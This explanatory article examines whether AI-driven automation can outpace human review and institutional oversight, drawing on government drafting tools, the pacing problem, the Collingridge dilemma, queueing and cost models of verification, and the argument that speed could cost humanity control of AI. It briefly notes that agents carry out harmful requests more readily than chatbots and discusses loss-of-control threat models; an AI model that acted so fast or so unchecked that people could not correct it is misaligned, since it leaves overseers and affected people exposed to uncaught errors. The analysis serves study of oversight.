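# Whether AI-driven automation can move faster than human deliberation and institutional oversight

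## What it means for automation to outrun oversight

Automation outruns oversight when machines produce work or take actions faster than the people responsible can check and correct them. Engineers and psychologists have studied versions of this problem for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industry. Language models have made it much more widespread, because they write letters, answer customers and analyse data in a small fraction of the time a person needs, and almost any office can use them. Some researchers conclude that human judgement and public institutions cannot keep up, and some fear that humans will lose control of advanced AI as a result. Others think that organisations adopt new tools slowly enough for oversight to adapt, or that speed is not the problem.

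The UK Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter* is a small, ordinary example. The department gets about 1,000 outside queries a month that need a reply, on subjects such as school admissions and school food. Without the tool, staff find the right briefing document and write an answer from it, which takes about 30 minutes. With it, they paste in the query and get back a draft email. The department expects drafting time to fall to about a minute and the finished tool to handle 800 of the 1,000 queries. These forecasts come from the government's record of the tool, published in December 2025, when the tool was a pilot and user testing had not begun.

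If the forecasts are right, drafting will fall from 400 hours a month to about 13. A person still reads every draft, edits it if necessary, copies it into a new email and checks it again before sending. The record has no figure for how long this takes. At five minutes a letter, checking would take 67 hours a month, five times as long as the drafting, though the department would still spend far less time than before. At twenty seconds a letter, it would take under five hours, but each check would be little more than a glance. Staff who wrote letters by hand had to open the briefing document, whereas a reviewer can check a finished draft without opening it. The full version of the tool will draw on about 400 documents of 20 to 200 pages each.

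Other offices rely on the same safeguard, having a person review the machine's work before it reaches the public. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, a pilot with 30 users in 2025, puts each machine-drafted letter through several layers of human review and approval. South Australia's energy and water ombudsman (EWOSA) does not let AI make final decisions about complaints, and its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* requires staff to approve any substantive AI-written letter before it goes out. How well this safeguard works in any of these offices depends on what the reviewers can do in the time available.

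### Language models and agents

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which words come next, and it writes by repeating such predictions. In the education department's tool, software first searches the briefing documents for relevant passages and passes them to the model along with the query. The model uses them to write an email, and the process then stops until a person acts.

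An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent in the same office might look up the sender's earlier letters, write the reply, send it and update the file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as spreading rapidly and points out that a safe model does not guarantee a safe agent, since the instructions, tools and surroundings also matter. A model is often more likely to carry out harmful requests as an agent than as a chatbot. The practical difference for oversight is that a drafting tool waits for its user by default, while an agent carries on unless somebody has built in a stop.

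### What deliberation and oversight need time for

Deliberation means weighing reasons and evidence, alone or together, before making a decision. Oversight means watching what a system or organisation does, with the power to stop or correct it. For example, a council deliberates when it debates whether to buy a drafting tool, and a supervisor oversees the tool's use by sampling the letters it produces. The two overlap in practice because good oversight includes recognising when a case needs more thought, as *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) stresses.

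In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a fuller definition, which came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They describe oversight as a deliberate activity for which somebody has to assign and train people. The overseer must monitor the system and intervene when needed, which requires enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it. They count available time among the conditions for doing this well. They also warn of an illusion of control, where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

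*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on a stricter test from earlier work, under which the overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough, be in command of themselves (not exhausted, for instance) and want to do the job properly. When work speeds up, knowledge and alertness decline first, even if the rules stay the same. A reviewer facing 200 drafts in a morning may be too rushed and tired to judge them well, but still has the formal power to reject any of them.

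Having a "human in the loop", a person who must approve or can override what an automated system does, does not guarantee meaningful oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who is part of the decision process from an overseer who stands outside it, ready to intervene, and concludes that a person who merely rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight.

Suppose a draft letter gives a parent the wrong deadline for a school appeal. Someone has to notice that the date looks odd, read the briefing document to understand the rule, and perhaps ask the policy team whether the document is out of date. Somebody then decides what the right answer is, and the office corrects the letter, the document, and any letters already sent with the same mistake. Software can speed up parts of this, such as searching old letters. Consulting is harder to speed up because it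 depends on other people being free and having had time to think. Deliberation is mostly understanding the rule, consulting and deciding. Oversight also requires noticing the error and correcting it in time.

Review capacity is the amount of work that the available reviewers can check properly in a given time. A team with 100 hours a month for review can check 1,200 letters if a proper check takes five minutes, and 400 if it takes fifteen. Only proper checks count towards capacity, because a team can always appear to keep up by checking less. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, says that when volume persistently exceeds a capacity that grows slowly, review becomes nominal, meaning that approvals continue without scrutiny.

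### Three levels

Automation can outrun oversight at the level of a single task and its reviewer, an institution and its incoming work, or a society and its laws. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish the radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient from the designer who watches a system drift over many cases and retrains it, and from the compliance officer who enforces the rules. They place all three in a larger hierarchy of management, regulators and government. Readers can easily mistake evidence about one level for evidence about another.

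The drafted letter is an example at the level of the task, where time is measured in minutes. At the level of the institution, the pressure can come from outside. Residents of Newport, in Wales, are using AI to write to their council, which describes a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing" (Thomas, 2026, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). Even if such a council had banned AI from its own offices, it would still have to answer the extra correspondence.

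A rising caseload does not prove this, though. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (2026), which investigates complaints about councils, reported its busiest year on record for casework. It attributed this to public trust and is still studying the underlying reasons with a fellow ombudsman. Carey reported in *Ombudsman launches new AI assistant for complainants* that the same office now offers complainants an AI assistant and has promised that a person will still make every decision. The number of people making decisions therefore limits how many cases the office can decide.

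Institutions can also speed up their own reading. The UK's housing ministry has backed a tool that analyses residents' responses to planning consultations. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that the tool cut the time for this work from around 18.5 hours to about 16 minutes in an initial trial. At that rate, a planning office could handle far more responses than before, but the time saved does not show whether any planner still reads what a particular resident wrote.

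Whether automation has outrun oversight can depend on what is measured, as a case from the US state of Georgia shows. In December 2025 Lee Spell, who manages Kingsland, a city of some 20,000 people, wanted rules for data centres in place before one arrived. Spell gave ChatGPT a set of regulations that another county had been considering and asked for a Kingsland version. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance*, which draws on Spell's chat history, reports that the drafting took under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 less than three months later. Drafting became much faster, but the institution still took weeks to act. The city also regulated a technology early, possibly with ChatGPT's help. Before the vote, one council member praised the work and added, "I don't know who put it together". There was time for deliberation in the weeks before the vote, but these facts do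 not show that anyone weighed the text.

Oversight can also keep pace at the top and fail lower down. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and *Flow-by-Flow* points out that such rules presuppose reviewers who still have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve. Legislators can act in time while a hospital's overseers approve everything without scrutiny. Oversight can also be uneven within a single office, which can check every outgoing letter carefully and still be overwhelmed by incoming ones.

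### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

In *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, an ASU News article, the law professor Gary Marchant uses the term "the pacing problem" for technology moving faster than governance and regulation. He had argued at length in 2011 that new technologies are developing at an accelerating pace while the legal institutions that oversee them are, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures tend to take up a subject when a crisis forces them to, and may not return to it for decades. Agencies must produce more and more analysis before a rule will survive in court, and courts follow precedent by design.

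According to Marchant, some problems end up under outdated rules, and others escape meaningful oversight altogether. American air-quality law is an example of outdated rules. In 1990 Congress tied a set of graduated penalties to the ozone standard then in force, in a statute that also told the regulator to review that standard every five years. When the regulator changed the standard in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense, and years of litigation and repair followed. Marchant also listed technologies that had developed without any comprehensive regulatory framework, including genetic testing and new forms of surveillance.

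This is at best suggestive evidence for a general law. Marchant relied largely on selected cases and the testimony of experts in each field, called the cases anecdotal, and acknowledged a dispute over how much rule-making had slowed. Marchant also granted that premature rules can lock in a poor technology and that slow law gives people some stability. Critics question whether pace is the problem at all. Marchant saw two ways to close the gap, slowing the technology or speeding up the law, and thought history made slowing the technology very unlikely. People still disagree about that judgement.

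The Collingridge dilemma concerns knowledge as well as speed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that society can control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". A faster parliament would ease the pacing problem but would not resolve the dilemma, because it still would not know enough about the harms when it acted early.

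The dilemma applies to the education department too. Its record lists a return to manual drafting as the fallback if the tool is unavailable. That is easy during a pilot, but it may not be after some years in which nobody has drafted by hand. Collingridge advised keeping decisions correctable and options open, for instance by preferring many small units to a few huge ones. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this part of his work.

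Past technologies have been easier to control than the dilemma alone would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, finds that control usually arrives late and then catches up. Industrial countries, for example, put millions of polluting cars on the road and reduced their emissions afterwards. Control worked well where the harm came through familiar mechanisms, such as known pollutants, or where engineers could build in layers of protection, as in aviation. It worked less well with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits language models. Catching up also counts as success only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe much the same problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers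 who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

People draw different conclusions from this. Some argue that speed will take decisions out of human hands or, more narrowly, that checking must fall behind once producing work takes little effort. Others reply that AI spreads through organisations slowly enough to govern, or that oversight fails for reasons that have little to do with speed. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how much faster writing, customer service and analysis have become, whether reviewers still catch errors at the new volume, and whether courts, journals and public offices are coping with what now reaches them. People also disagree about whether AI can take over part of the checking, how quickly governments act, whether they can slow deployment when they want to, and how many mistakes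 and omissions people can still catch and repair before they do lasting harm.

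## The argument that speed takes decisions out of human hands

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made the basic argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He disputed the belief that people can always step in and correct a machine because they built it. Machines already worked far faster than people over a limited range of tasks, he argued, so an operator might not understand what a machine had been doing until long after it had finished. Even sound criticism would then come too late. People could lose "effective control of our machines" because they react too slowly, just as a driver who brakes on seeing a wall may still hit it.

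Wiener thought that people in such cases usually lack information. A patient with ataxia has sound muscles but falls over because the body sends back no reliable signal of its position. Similarly, people may hold the off switch and not know until too late when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory does its damage over months, but the owner takes even longer to find out. Effective oversight therefore depends on how long people take to notice, understand and act compared with how long the process takes to do serious harm, and either can take seconds or years.

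Programs that learned to play checkers could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and Wiener concluded that they had escaped the programmer's complete control. This is modest evidence, because losing a game to a program doesn't mean losing the ability to switch it off. Wiener's warning was also limited to machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can intervene before they finish. With such machines, people "had better be quite sure" that they have specified the purpose they really want. Fast action is less worrying when people can undo it or have specified its goal correctly.

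### From slow reactions to a lost future

In 2024 Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart turned this worry into an argument about humanity's survival. They wrote it for AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* has four steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, here a threat to humanity as a whole):

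1. Advances in AI may bring very rapid change, in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change leaves people less able to control events, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could come to move so fast that people have almost no part in them.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

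The distance a car needs to stop illustrates the argument. A driver doing 15 metres a second who takes one second to react travels 15 metres before the brakes engage, and then perhaps another 15 while slowing down. Perfect brakes would remove only the braking distance. At 30 metres a second, the same driver with perfect brakes would still travel 30 metres. In oversight, the brakes are the power to stop or correct a system. The reaction time is everything that has to happen before anybody uses that power, and a better off switch does not shorten it.

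In the second step, AI Impacts includes noticing problems, responding while they are small, foreseeing them, and understanding a situation before choosing what to do. Some of these activities take far longer than others. An alert clerk can notice an odd date in seconds, but preparing for a problem nobody has met before may take years. People can therefore lose control in part, with no chance to prepare for trouble but perhaps still able to react once they see it.

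"Speed" can mean four things in the argument, and they concern different people. In everyday deployment, it means that AI systems act much faster than the people they replace. Suppose an agent replaced the education department's drafting tool, answering 800 letters a month and sending them without approval. At a minute per letter, it would finish in about 13 hours. If 80 of the letters concerned school appeals and the briefing document gave the wrong deadline, all 80 families could have the wrong date before any of them wrote back. A clerk who spent half an hour on each letter would need 40 hours to make the same mistake 80 times, and a colleague or an angry parent might well stop it partway through.

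Speed can also mean that new AI systems arrive much faster than comparably important technologies did in the past. Researchers, companies and governments must then react to the pace of AI progress, regardless of how quickly any one system completes a task. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worried in 2021 about the interval between the first serious warnings and the arrival of highly capable AI agents. If that interval is short, the warnings have little time to affect research or policy.

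The remaining two meanings concern the effects of AI progress. AI may help produce other technologies, such as weapons, much faster, and technological change may alter society more quickly. Both depend on more than AI, since a new weapon needs factories, and social change depends partly on how many ordinary offices adopt the tools and how they use them. Evidence for one kind of speed is therefore weak evidence for another. An office might manage its drafting tool well even if AI progressed much too fast for Congress to keep up.

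### A legislature out of step

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described that second problem in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. According to Amodei, AI models had gone in four years from hardly producing one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Congress can take several years to act on anything. Amodei saw reason for this slowness, since governments have grave powers and should seldom use them in haste, but he worried that the measures policymakers had begun to take were "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

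The essay judges the delay to be a year but does not measure it. A delay of that length matters more for AI than for most technologies because AI changes more in the meantime. A safety rule written for last year's AI model may not cover what this year's can do, whereas a rule for a slowly improving product may still fit it a year later.

Amodei's account suggests that slow procedure is only part of the problem. A few years earlier, many policymakers saw AI as another consumer app, and even those who expected much more did not know what form its dangers would take, a difficulty Amodei connects to the Collingridge dilemma. Anthropic first supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, partly because stricter rules might have missed the real risks, and only later called for binding tests. Congress could have passed a law in 2023 if it had moved faster, but it would not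 have known what to put in it. Some of the delay came from waiting for evidence, which would have been necessary however fast Congress worked.

Amodei also runs one of the companies that set the pace. He sees early what new models can do, which is a reason to take his warning seriously. He also has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is extraordinarily powerful, and in what any rules say. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised money to support it. These interests don't make his diagnosis wrong, but the gap between AI and government depends partly on companies such as Anthropic, which choose how fast to build. Amodei wrote that "Treebeard and his forest are waking up", meaning that he thought policymakers were becoming unusually willing to act.

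### Legitimacy as well as quality

Besides the complaint that hurried people decide badly, political theorists argue that a hurried decision may lack legitimacy, the quality that gives even people who opposed a decision a reason to accept it. In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), Scheuerman writes that most modern democratic theorists assume deliberation must be unhurried if many people are to take part, a wide range of views and interests is to get a proper hearing, and the result is to be reasonable "and thereby legitimate". On this view, months of argument help entitle a law to obedience, as well as helping people find mistakes in it.

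Scheuerman, a political scientist, also argued that time pressure tends to favor the executive. Since at least the eighteenth century, constitutional writers have associated legislatures with slow deliberation and presidents or ministers with quick action. Alexander Hamilton defended a single American president partly because one person could act with "dispatch". If events constantly seem to demand a quick response, and everyone believes the executive is best able to give one, power will tend to move there. Parliaments and the public would then lose control of decisions long before humans as a whole did. Scheuerman added that only systematic research could show whether social and economic acceleration had enlarged executive power.

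The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa calls the underlying problem "democratic desynchronization". In the interview *Acceleration theory, temporal regimes, and politics today* (Torres and Rosa, 2021), he describes democracy as people working out together what they should do, with voting as only one part of it. He argues that markets, media and new technologies now move too fast for people to do this properly. Rosa does not object to speed itself, and prefers a fast ambulance to a slow one. But he thinks voters who feel powerless are wrong to seek a remedy in a strong leader who promises quick results.

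*In praise of sluggish politics* (Eagleton, 2024) reports that the political theorist Jonathan White treats long-windedness as one of democracy's virtues. That view could become an excuse for any delay. An essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2017) draws a useful distinction between slowness that is part of democracy's design and slowness caused by its malfunction. A parliament that spends a year hearing objections is an example of the first kind, and one deadlocked for a year is an example of the second.

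This version of the argument is harder to answer with better technology. Even if the data-centre ordinance that ChatGPT drafted for Kingsland, Georgia, is excellent, residents have some reason to complain about how it was made if nobody on the council weighed it before voting. A better AI model could improve the ordinance but would not resolve that complaint. Speed would not be to blame, though, since the council had weeks to deliberate.

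How much time legitimacy requires is much less clear. Scheuerman ended with doubts about the traditional picture. Early writers on deliberation lived when representatives travelled for days to meet and news took weeks to arrive, so some of the slowness they described came from travel and mail. Modern executives are also large bureaucracies that often take a long time over simple things. The time spent moving people and papers can shrink a great deal, but the time needed to listen to an objection and change one's mind probably cannot shrink nearly as much.

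The evidence that speed has already weakened democracy is also thin. The political scientist van Kersbergen, in *SLOMODEMO proposal*, a plan for research on this question, complains that the theory of social acceleration "lacks causal and empirical precision". Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, denies any general link between speed and loss of control. Governments can regulate some fast-moving investment decisions, yet they struggle with ageing populations and global warming, which develop over decades. Politicians can also manage the appearance of haste, as when a mayor promises an immediate response in public and consults widely in private. These are good reasons to reject a law-like link between speed and lost control, but they do not show that speed is harmless.

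### Where the argument is weakest

One of the objections AI Impacts published alongside its argument is to the first step. Many technologies have sped up the world, and it is unclear that AI will speed it up much more than the others did. The best reply is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, two researchers who study humanity's long-term future. Electricity and railways helped people do research, but AI may be able to do the research itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that the total thinking work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the two totals are similar in size, AI's growth will largely determine how fast their sum grows.

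Even a much more cautious figure shows why. Suppose human and AI research effort each start at 100, and in a year human effort grows by 5% while AI effort only doubles. The total rises from 200 to 305, an increase of more than 50%, compared with 5% for humans alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years.

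They acknowledge that more research effort does not produce proportional progress. Mathematics and computer science can speed up enormously because researchers can do most of the work on a computer, while particle physics and drug development need slow or expensive experiments. The reply is therefore strong for AI progress and some sciences. It applies much less to how quickly an education department or a hospital will change, because that depends on adoption.

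A more radical objection is that people never had much control over events. If civilisation has survived mainly through luck, or because most dangers turned out to be smaller than they looked, losing that control would matter little. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer with a thought experiment in which the century from 1925 to 2025 happens ten times faster. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

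This is one participant's view of something that did not happen, and a sceptic could say that much in the crisis depended on luck. Ordinary regulation is a better reply. Governments controlled car pollution late but successfully, which shows that people can correct a harm they did not prevent. Correction is also a form of steering, but it takes time, as planning does, and it worked here because the harm built up slowly enough for people to measure it, argue about it and pass laws.

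The acceleration matters because it would be uneven. If every process in history, including human thought, ran ten times faster, the same events would happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the uneven case to living through the last century's technological changes while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. During the pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out, and its rules required at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. AI could shorten some of this work, and AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the objection that the pace at which people can take part is not fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI advisers might help a great deal, but still expect human brains and institutional schedules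 to slow decisions.

The last of the four steps, from lost control to a bad future, needs the most additional support. AI Impacts notes that anyone predicting something as rare as the destruction of humanity should face a high burden of proof. Discussing a related argument, it also observes that people already own software far better than they are at many tasks, and have not generally lost power by letting it make decisions. The best reply is Wiener's condition, that such delegation is safe while the software pursues what its owners want and they can change its instructions when it does not. The step to catastrophe thus depends on whether developers can give advanced AI the right goals, which speed alone does not determine. The first three steps can hold without the last, since an office can lose control of its correspondence, or a legislature of a policy, with no threat to humanity. Establishing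 that kind of lost control takes much less evidence.

Public opinion does not help much with the burden of proof. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), Grace and Young polled about 570 Americans in what they called a small and scrappy survey. The speed argument was among the three that most raised people's estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe. But in the main round of 500 people, the average increase across all the arguments was only about 1.3%. People found a dummy argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, the third most compelling.

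Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Almost any powerful technology speeds something up, so the argument seems to give us reason to fear all of them and little help in choosing which to fear. This objection succeeds against an argument from speed alone. The best reply is to restore Wiener's other condition, that the action is irrevocable, and to add that AI may speed up many kinds of work at once while the people who must respond to all of it stay about as fast as they were. This narrower argument doesn't apply equally to every invention, or to every use of AI. A missile launched in error may leave nobody time to do anything, but an office that has given a parent the wrong deadline for a school appeal can send a second letter if somebody notices the mistake before the real deadline passes.

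## Why checking can fall behind producing

Using AI to write a document faster does not by itself shorten the time a person needs to check it for errors, such as a wrong deadline. In a hypothetical office, ten writers each produce five reports a day, spending 96 minutes on each, and one reviewer spends 8 minutes checking each report. Checking all 50 takes 400 of the reviewer's 480 minutes. If an AI tool cuts writing time by 40%, to just under 58 minutes, the writers produce about 83 reports a day, which would take 667 minutes to check properly. The reviewer must then either leave about 23 reports a day unread or check them all in less than six minutes each.

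Checking fell behind because output rose by two-thirds while review capacity stayed at 60 reports a day. This would happen even if the AI wrote well and the reviewer worked hard.

The office can easily fix this by moving one writer to reviewing. The other nine then write 75 reports, which need 600 minutes of checking, and the two reviewers have 960. Every report gets its full eight minutes, and the office still produces 50% more reports than before. The shortfall therefore depends on how the office uses the time it saves. This fix assumes that a writer can do the reviewer's job. In a hospital or a law firm, few people may be qualified to sign work off, and training another can take years.

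### The limit on the speed-up

A short formula gives the most that faster production can add to checked output. Let P be the time needed to produce one item, C the time needed to check it, and s the number of times faster production becomes. If staff can divide their time freely between the two jobs, then

speed-up = (P + C) / (P/s + C)

In the invented office, P is 96 and C is 8. Cutting writing time by 40% makes s about 1.67, and the speed-up is 104/65.6, or about 1.6. Writing ten times faster gives a speed-up of 5.9, and a hundred times faster gives 11.6. The speed-up cannot pass 104/8, or 13, the limit when writing takes no time and everyone in the office reviews. This limit is one plus the ratio of production time to checking time, so slower checking lowers it. If the office keeps its single reviewer, it can check at most 60 reports a day, which limits the gain to 20%.

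This is a version of Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967. If part of a job cannot be split among many processors, that part limits how much extra processors can help. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI-assisted work, with AI agents as the processors and new human thinking as the part that cannot be split. It also mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, under which people use extra processors to take on more work in the same time. The additional work increases output but also gives reviewers more to check.

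The office cannot avoid the limit by checking only the bad reports, because it does not know in advance which reports are bad. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) bases its model on this point. Lawyers who verify drafted citations and customer service staff who read drafted replies before sending them have to spend time on every output, including the ones that turn out to be fine.

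*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides real values of P and C for a set of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to test its models. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task, and assessing a model's attempt took 109. GPT-5 produced its attempts about 90 times as fast as the experts, but its version beat the expert's only 39% of the time. When the researchers included the time for review, and for the expert to redo the whole task after each failure, the speed-up fell to 1.12 times. It was 1.39 times if the expert instead kept asking for new attempts.

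Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that GPT-5 could not have made this way of working more than about 3.6 times faster, even if every attempt had been acceptable. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, and fewer redos bring the speedup closer to that limit, but only quicker checking can raise it. The 109-minute checking time comes from graders in a study, and an ordinary supervisor might be quicker. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time spent reviewing the human expert's work. If that took 109 minutes too, the limit would be 4.7 times.

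### Delays before capacity runs out

Reports do not arrive evenly through the day, so delays can become serious while the reviewer still has some time to spare. In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer handles items that arrive at random and vary in how long they take. The average time from an item's arrival to the end of its check is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a reviewer can check 60 reports a day and 50 arrive, the average time from a report's arrival to the end of its check is a tenth of a working day, or 48 minutes. If 58 arrive, the average is half a day, or four hours, so a 16% rise in arrivals makes the delay five times as long. Variation in the length of checks explains only part of this increase. If every check took exactly eight minutes, the average would still rise from 28 minutes to just over two hours, because random arrivals bunch together. If 83 reports arrive each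 day, the backlog grows by 23 a day and the average never stabilizes. After 20 working days, about 467 reports are waiting, which is nearly eight days' work for the reviewer.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model mistakes that slip through review and come back later as extra work. In their example, which uses assumed rather than measured numbers, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of tasks return and need more than two hours of repair on average. The average human time per task falls to 51 minutes. Yet if working by hand would keep the team busy less than about three-quarters of the time, tasks wait longer with AI, because a few long repairs hold up everything behind them. On a busier team, AI shortens the wait. The example shows how an office can spend less time per task on average and still provide slower service overall. AI relieves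 an overloaded team only if review and expected repairs together take less human time than doing the work by hand.

A long queue also gives reviewers a good reason to check less, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate the risk of error below which a sensible reviewer would let a draft through unread. In one illustration, this threshold rose from about 11% to about 33% as risky drafts became more common and the queue grew. The reviewer would then pass a draft with a 25% chance of being wrong, which they would have examined when the queue was shorter.

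### Catalini, Hui and Wu's model

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) examine the same mismatch across a whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They compare two costs for every task.

The cost to automate is the difficulty of the task divided by the computing power and knowledge available, so it falls as either grows. The cost to verify is

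wage × feedback latency ÷ experience

where the wage is the checker's, and feedback latency is the time it takes for the world to reveal whether the work was right. That may be milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience is in the denominator because an expert can often see where something is heading without waiting for the outcome.

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the human wage. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety on that task. These two tests sort tasks into four zones. The table uses invented percentages to show what might happen as AI gets cheaper but checking does not.

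| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | 40% | 55% |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | 20% | 35% |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | 20% | 5% |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | 20% | 5% |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. In this example, it starts at zero (60% minus 60%) and rises to 30 percentage points (90% minus 60%). A gap of zero does not guarantee safety. A fifth of all tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone from the start, because some of the tasks that people can afford to check are ones that machines cannot yet do. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the danger comes from the unverified zone itself. The safe zone also grows in this example, so cheaper AI can increase both well-checked and unchecked work.

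A firm may leave its AI's work unchecked even when checking would prevent more harm than it costs, because other people bear part of the harm. Suppose a firm's AI agents handle 10,000 cases a month, and checking them all would cost £50,000 and prevent 100 errors that each do £1,000 of damage. The checks would be worthwhile for society, since they would prevent £100,000 of damage. But if the firm bears only 30% of that damage, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, checking saves it just £30,000. It does better by skipping the checks, which leaves other people with the remaining £70,000 of damage. The firm would gain from checking only if it bore more than half the damage.

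Catalini and colleagues use the term "Trojan Horse" externality for the harm to outsiders when work passes its tests and earns money but its faults appear later. They also say that firms underinvest in checking because its by-products, such as better tools and shared knowledge of what goes wrong, help their competitors too. The logic is the same as for pollution, and so are the remedies, mainly liability and compulsory insurance. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini advises policymakers to focus more on shaping such incentives than on slowing AI development, because competition makes limits on AI use unlikely to hold. The argument is weaker where customers bear the harm and can quickly tell who caused it, because the firm then loses their business.

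The model also includes a slower process called the Missing Junior Loop. People learn to check work by doing the work themselves. If AI takes over the routine tasks trainees used to do, fewer of them become experts, and checking gets more expensive. In the simplified version of the model, the long-run stock of experience equals the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If that time halves, experience eventually halves too, and each check costs twice as much at the same wage. The decline would be easy to miss because it is slow. If experience fades at 10% a year, it takes about seven years to get halfway to the new level.

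As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. This fall in junior employment does not yet show that checking has got worse. Firms could also pay trainees to practise on simulated cases, and Catalini and colleagues think AI could make such practice better than much on-the-job training. They see a limit, though, because a computer can probably do any task that it can simulate perfectly.

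### What the result depends on

In this model, the gap widens because more computing power lowers the cost of automating tasks but not the cost of verifying the work, which depends on human wages and experience. With enough computing power, every task becomes cheap to automate. If machines could check work reliably, both costs would fall, and the gap might not widen. The conclusion therefore depends most on the assumption that checking will continue to require human time.

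Catalini and colleagues defend this assumption partly by definition. When a check becomes measurable, as when a program either passes or fails an automated test, they reclassify it as execution, and they count only checks that still need a person as verification. This makes verification human by definition, but it doesn't show that much of it will be left to do. They also accept that firms will use AI to check AI, at a cost that falls towards zero, but argue that a checker built like the AI it checks will share its blind spots, so errors will get through while everyone feels safe. This is plausible, but they assume a large penalty for shared errors without estimating it, which would require tests of AI checkers.

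The formula probably also overstates the cost of feedback latency, the wait for a result. It multiplies the expert's wage by the whole wait, even if reading the work takes an hour, on the grounds that the expert remains responsible throughout. But one person can be responsible for many decisions at once. Slow feedback also makes long-term decisions hard to check whoever makes them. A corporate strategy takes just as long to prove right or wrong if a person wrote it, so AI adds to the problem mainly by producing more of these decisions.

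Checking time may not grow with the amount of work either. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes AI carrying out several steps in a row while a person checks only the last. An analyst might let it fetch the data, run the analysis and draft a report, then read only the report. Each extra step increases the production time AI can save without adding to the checking time. If gathering the data for a report in the invented office took another 200 minutes, and AI did that too, the ceiling would rise from 13 to 38.

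Errors build up along a chain of steps. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time, all five succeed only 77% of the time, and a clear, well-argued report may show no sign that the AI fetched last year's data. Demirer and colleagues find that the steps people hand to AI tend to sit next to each other in a job, which fits their theory, but this finding does not show that checking the last step catches mistakes made in the first.

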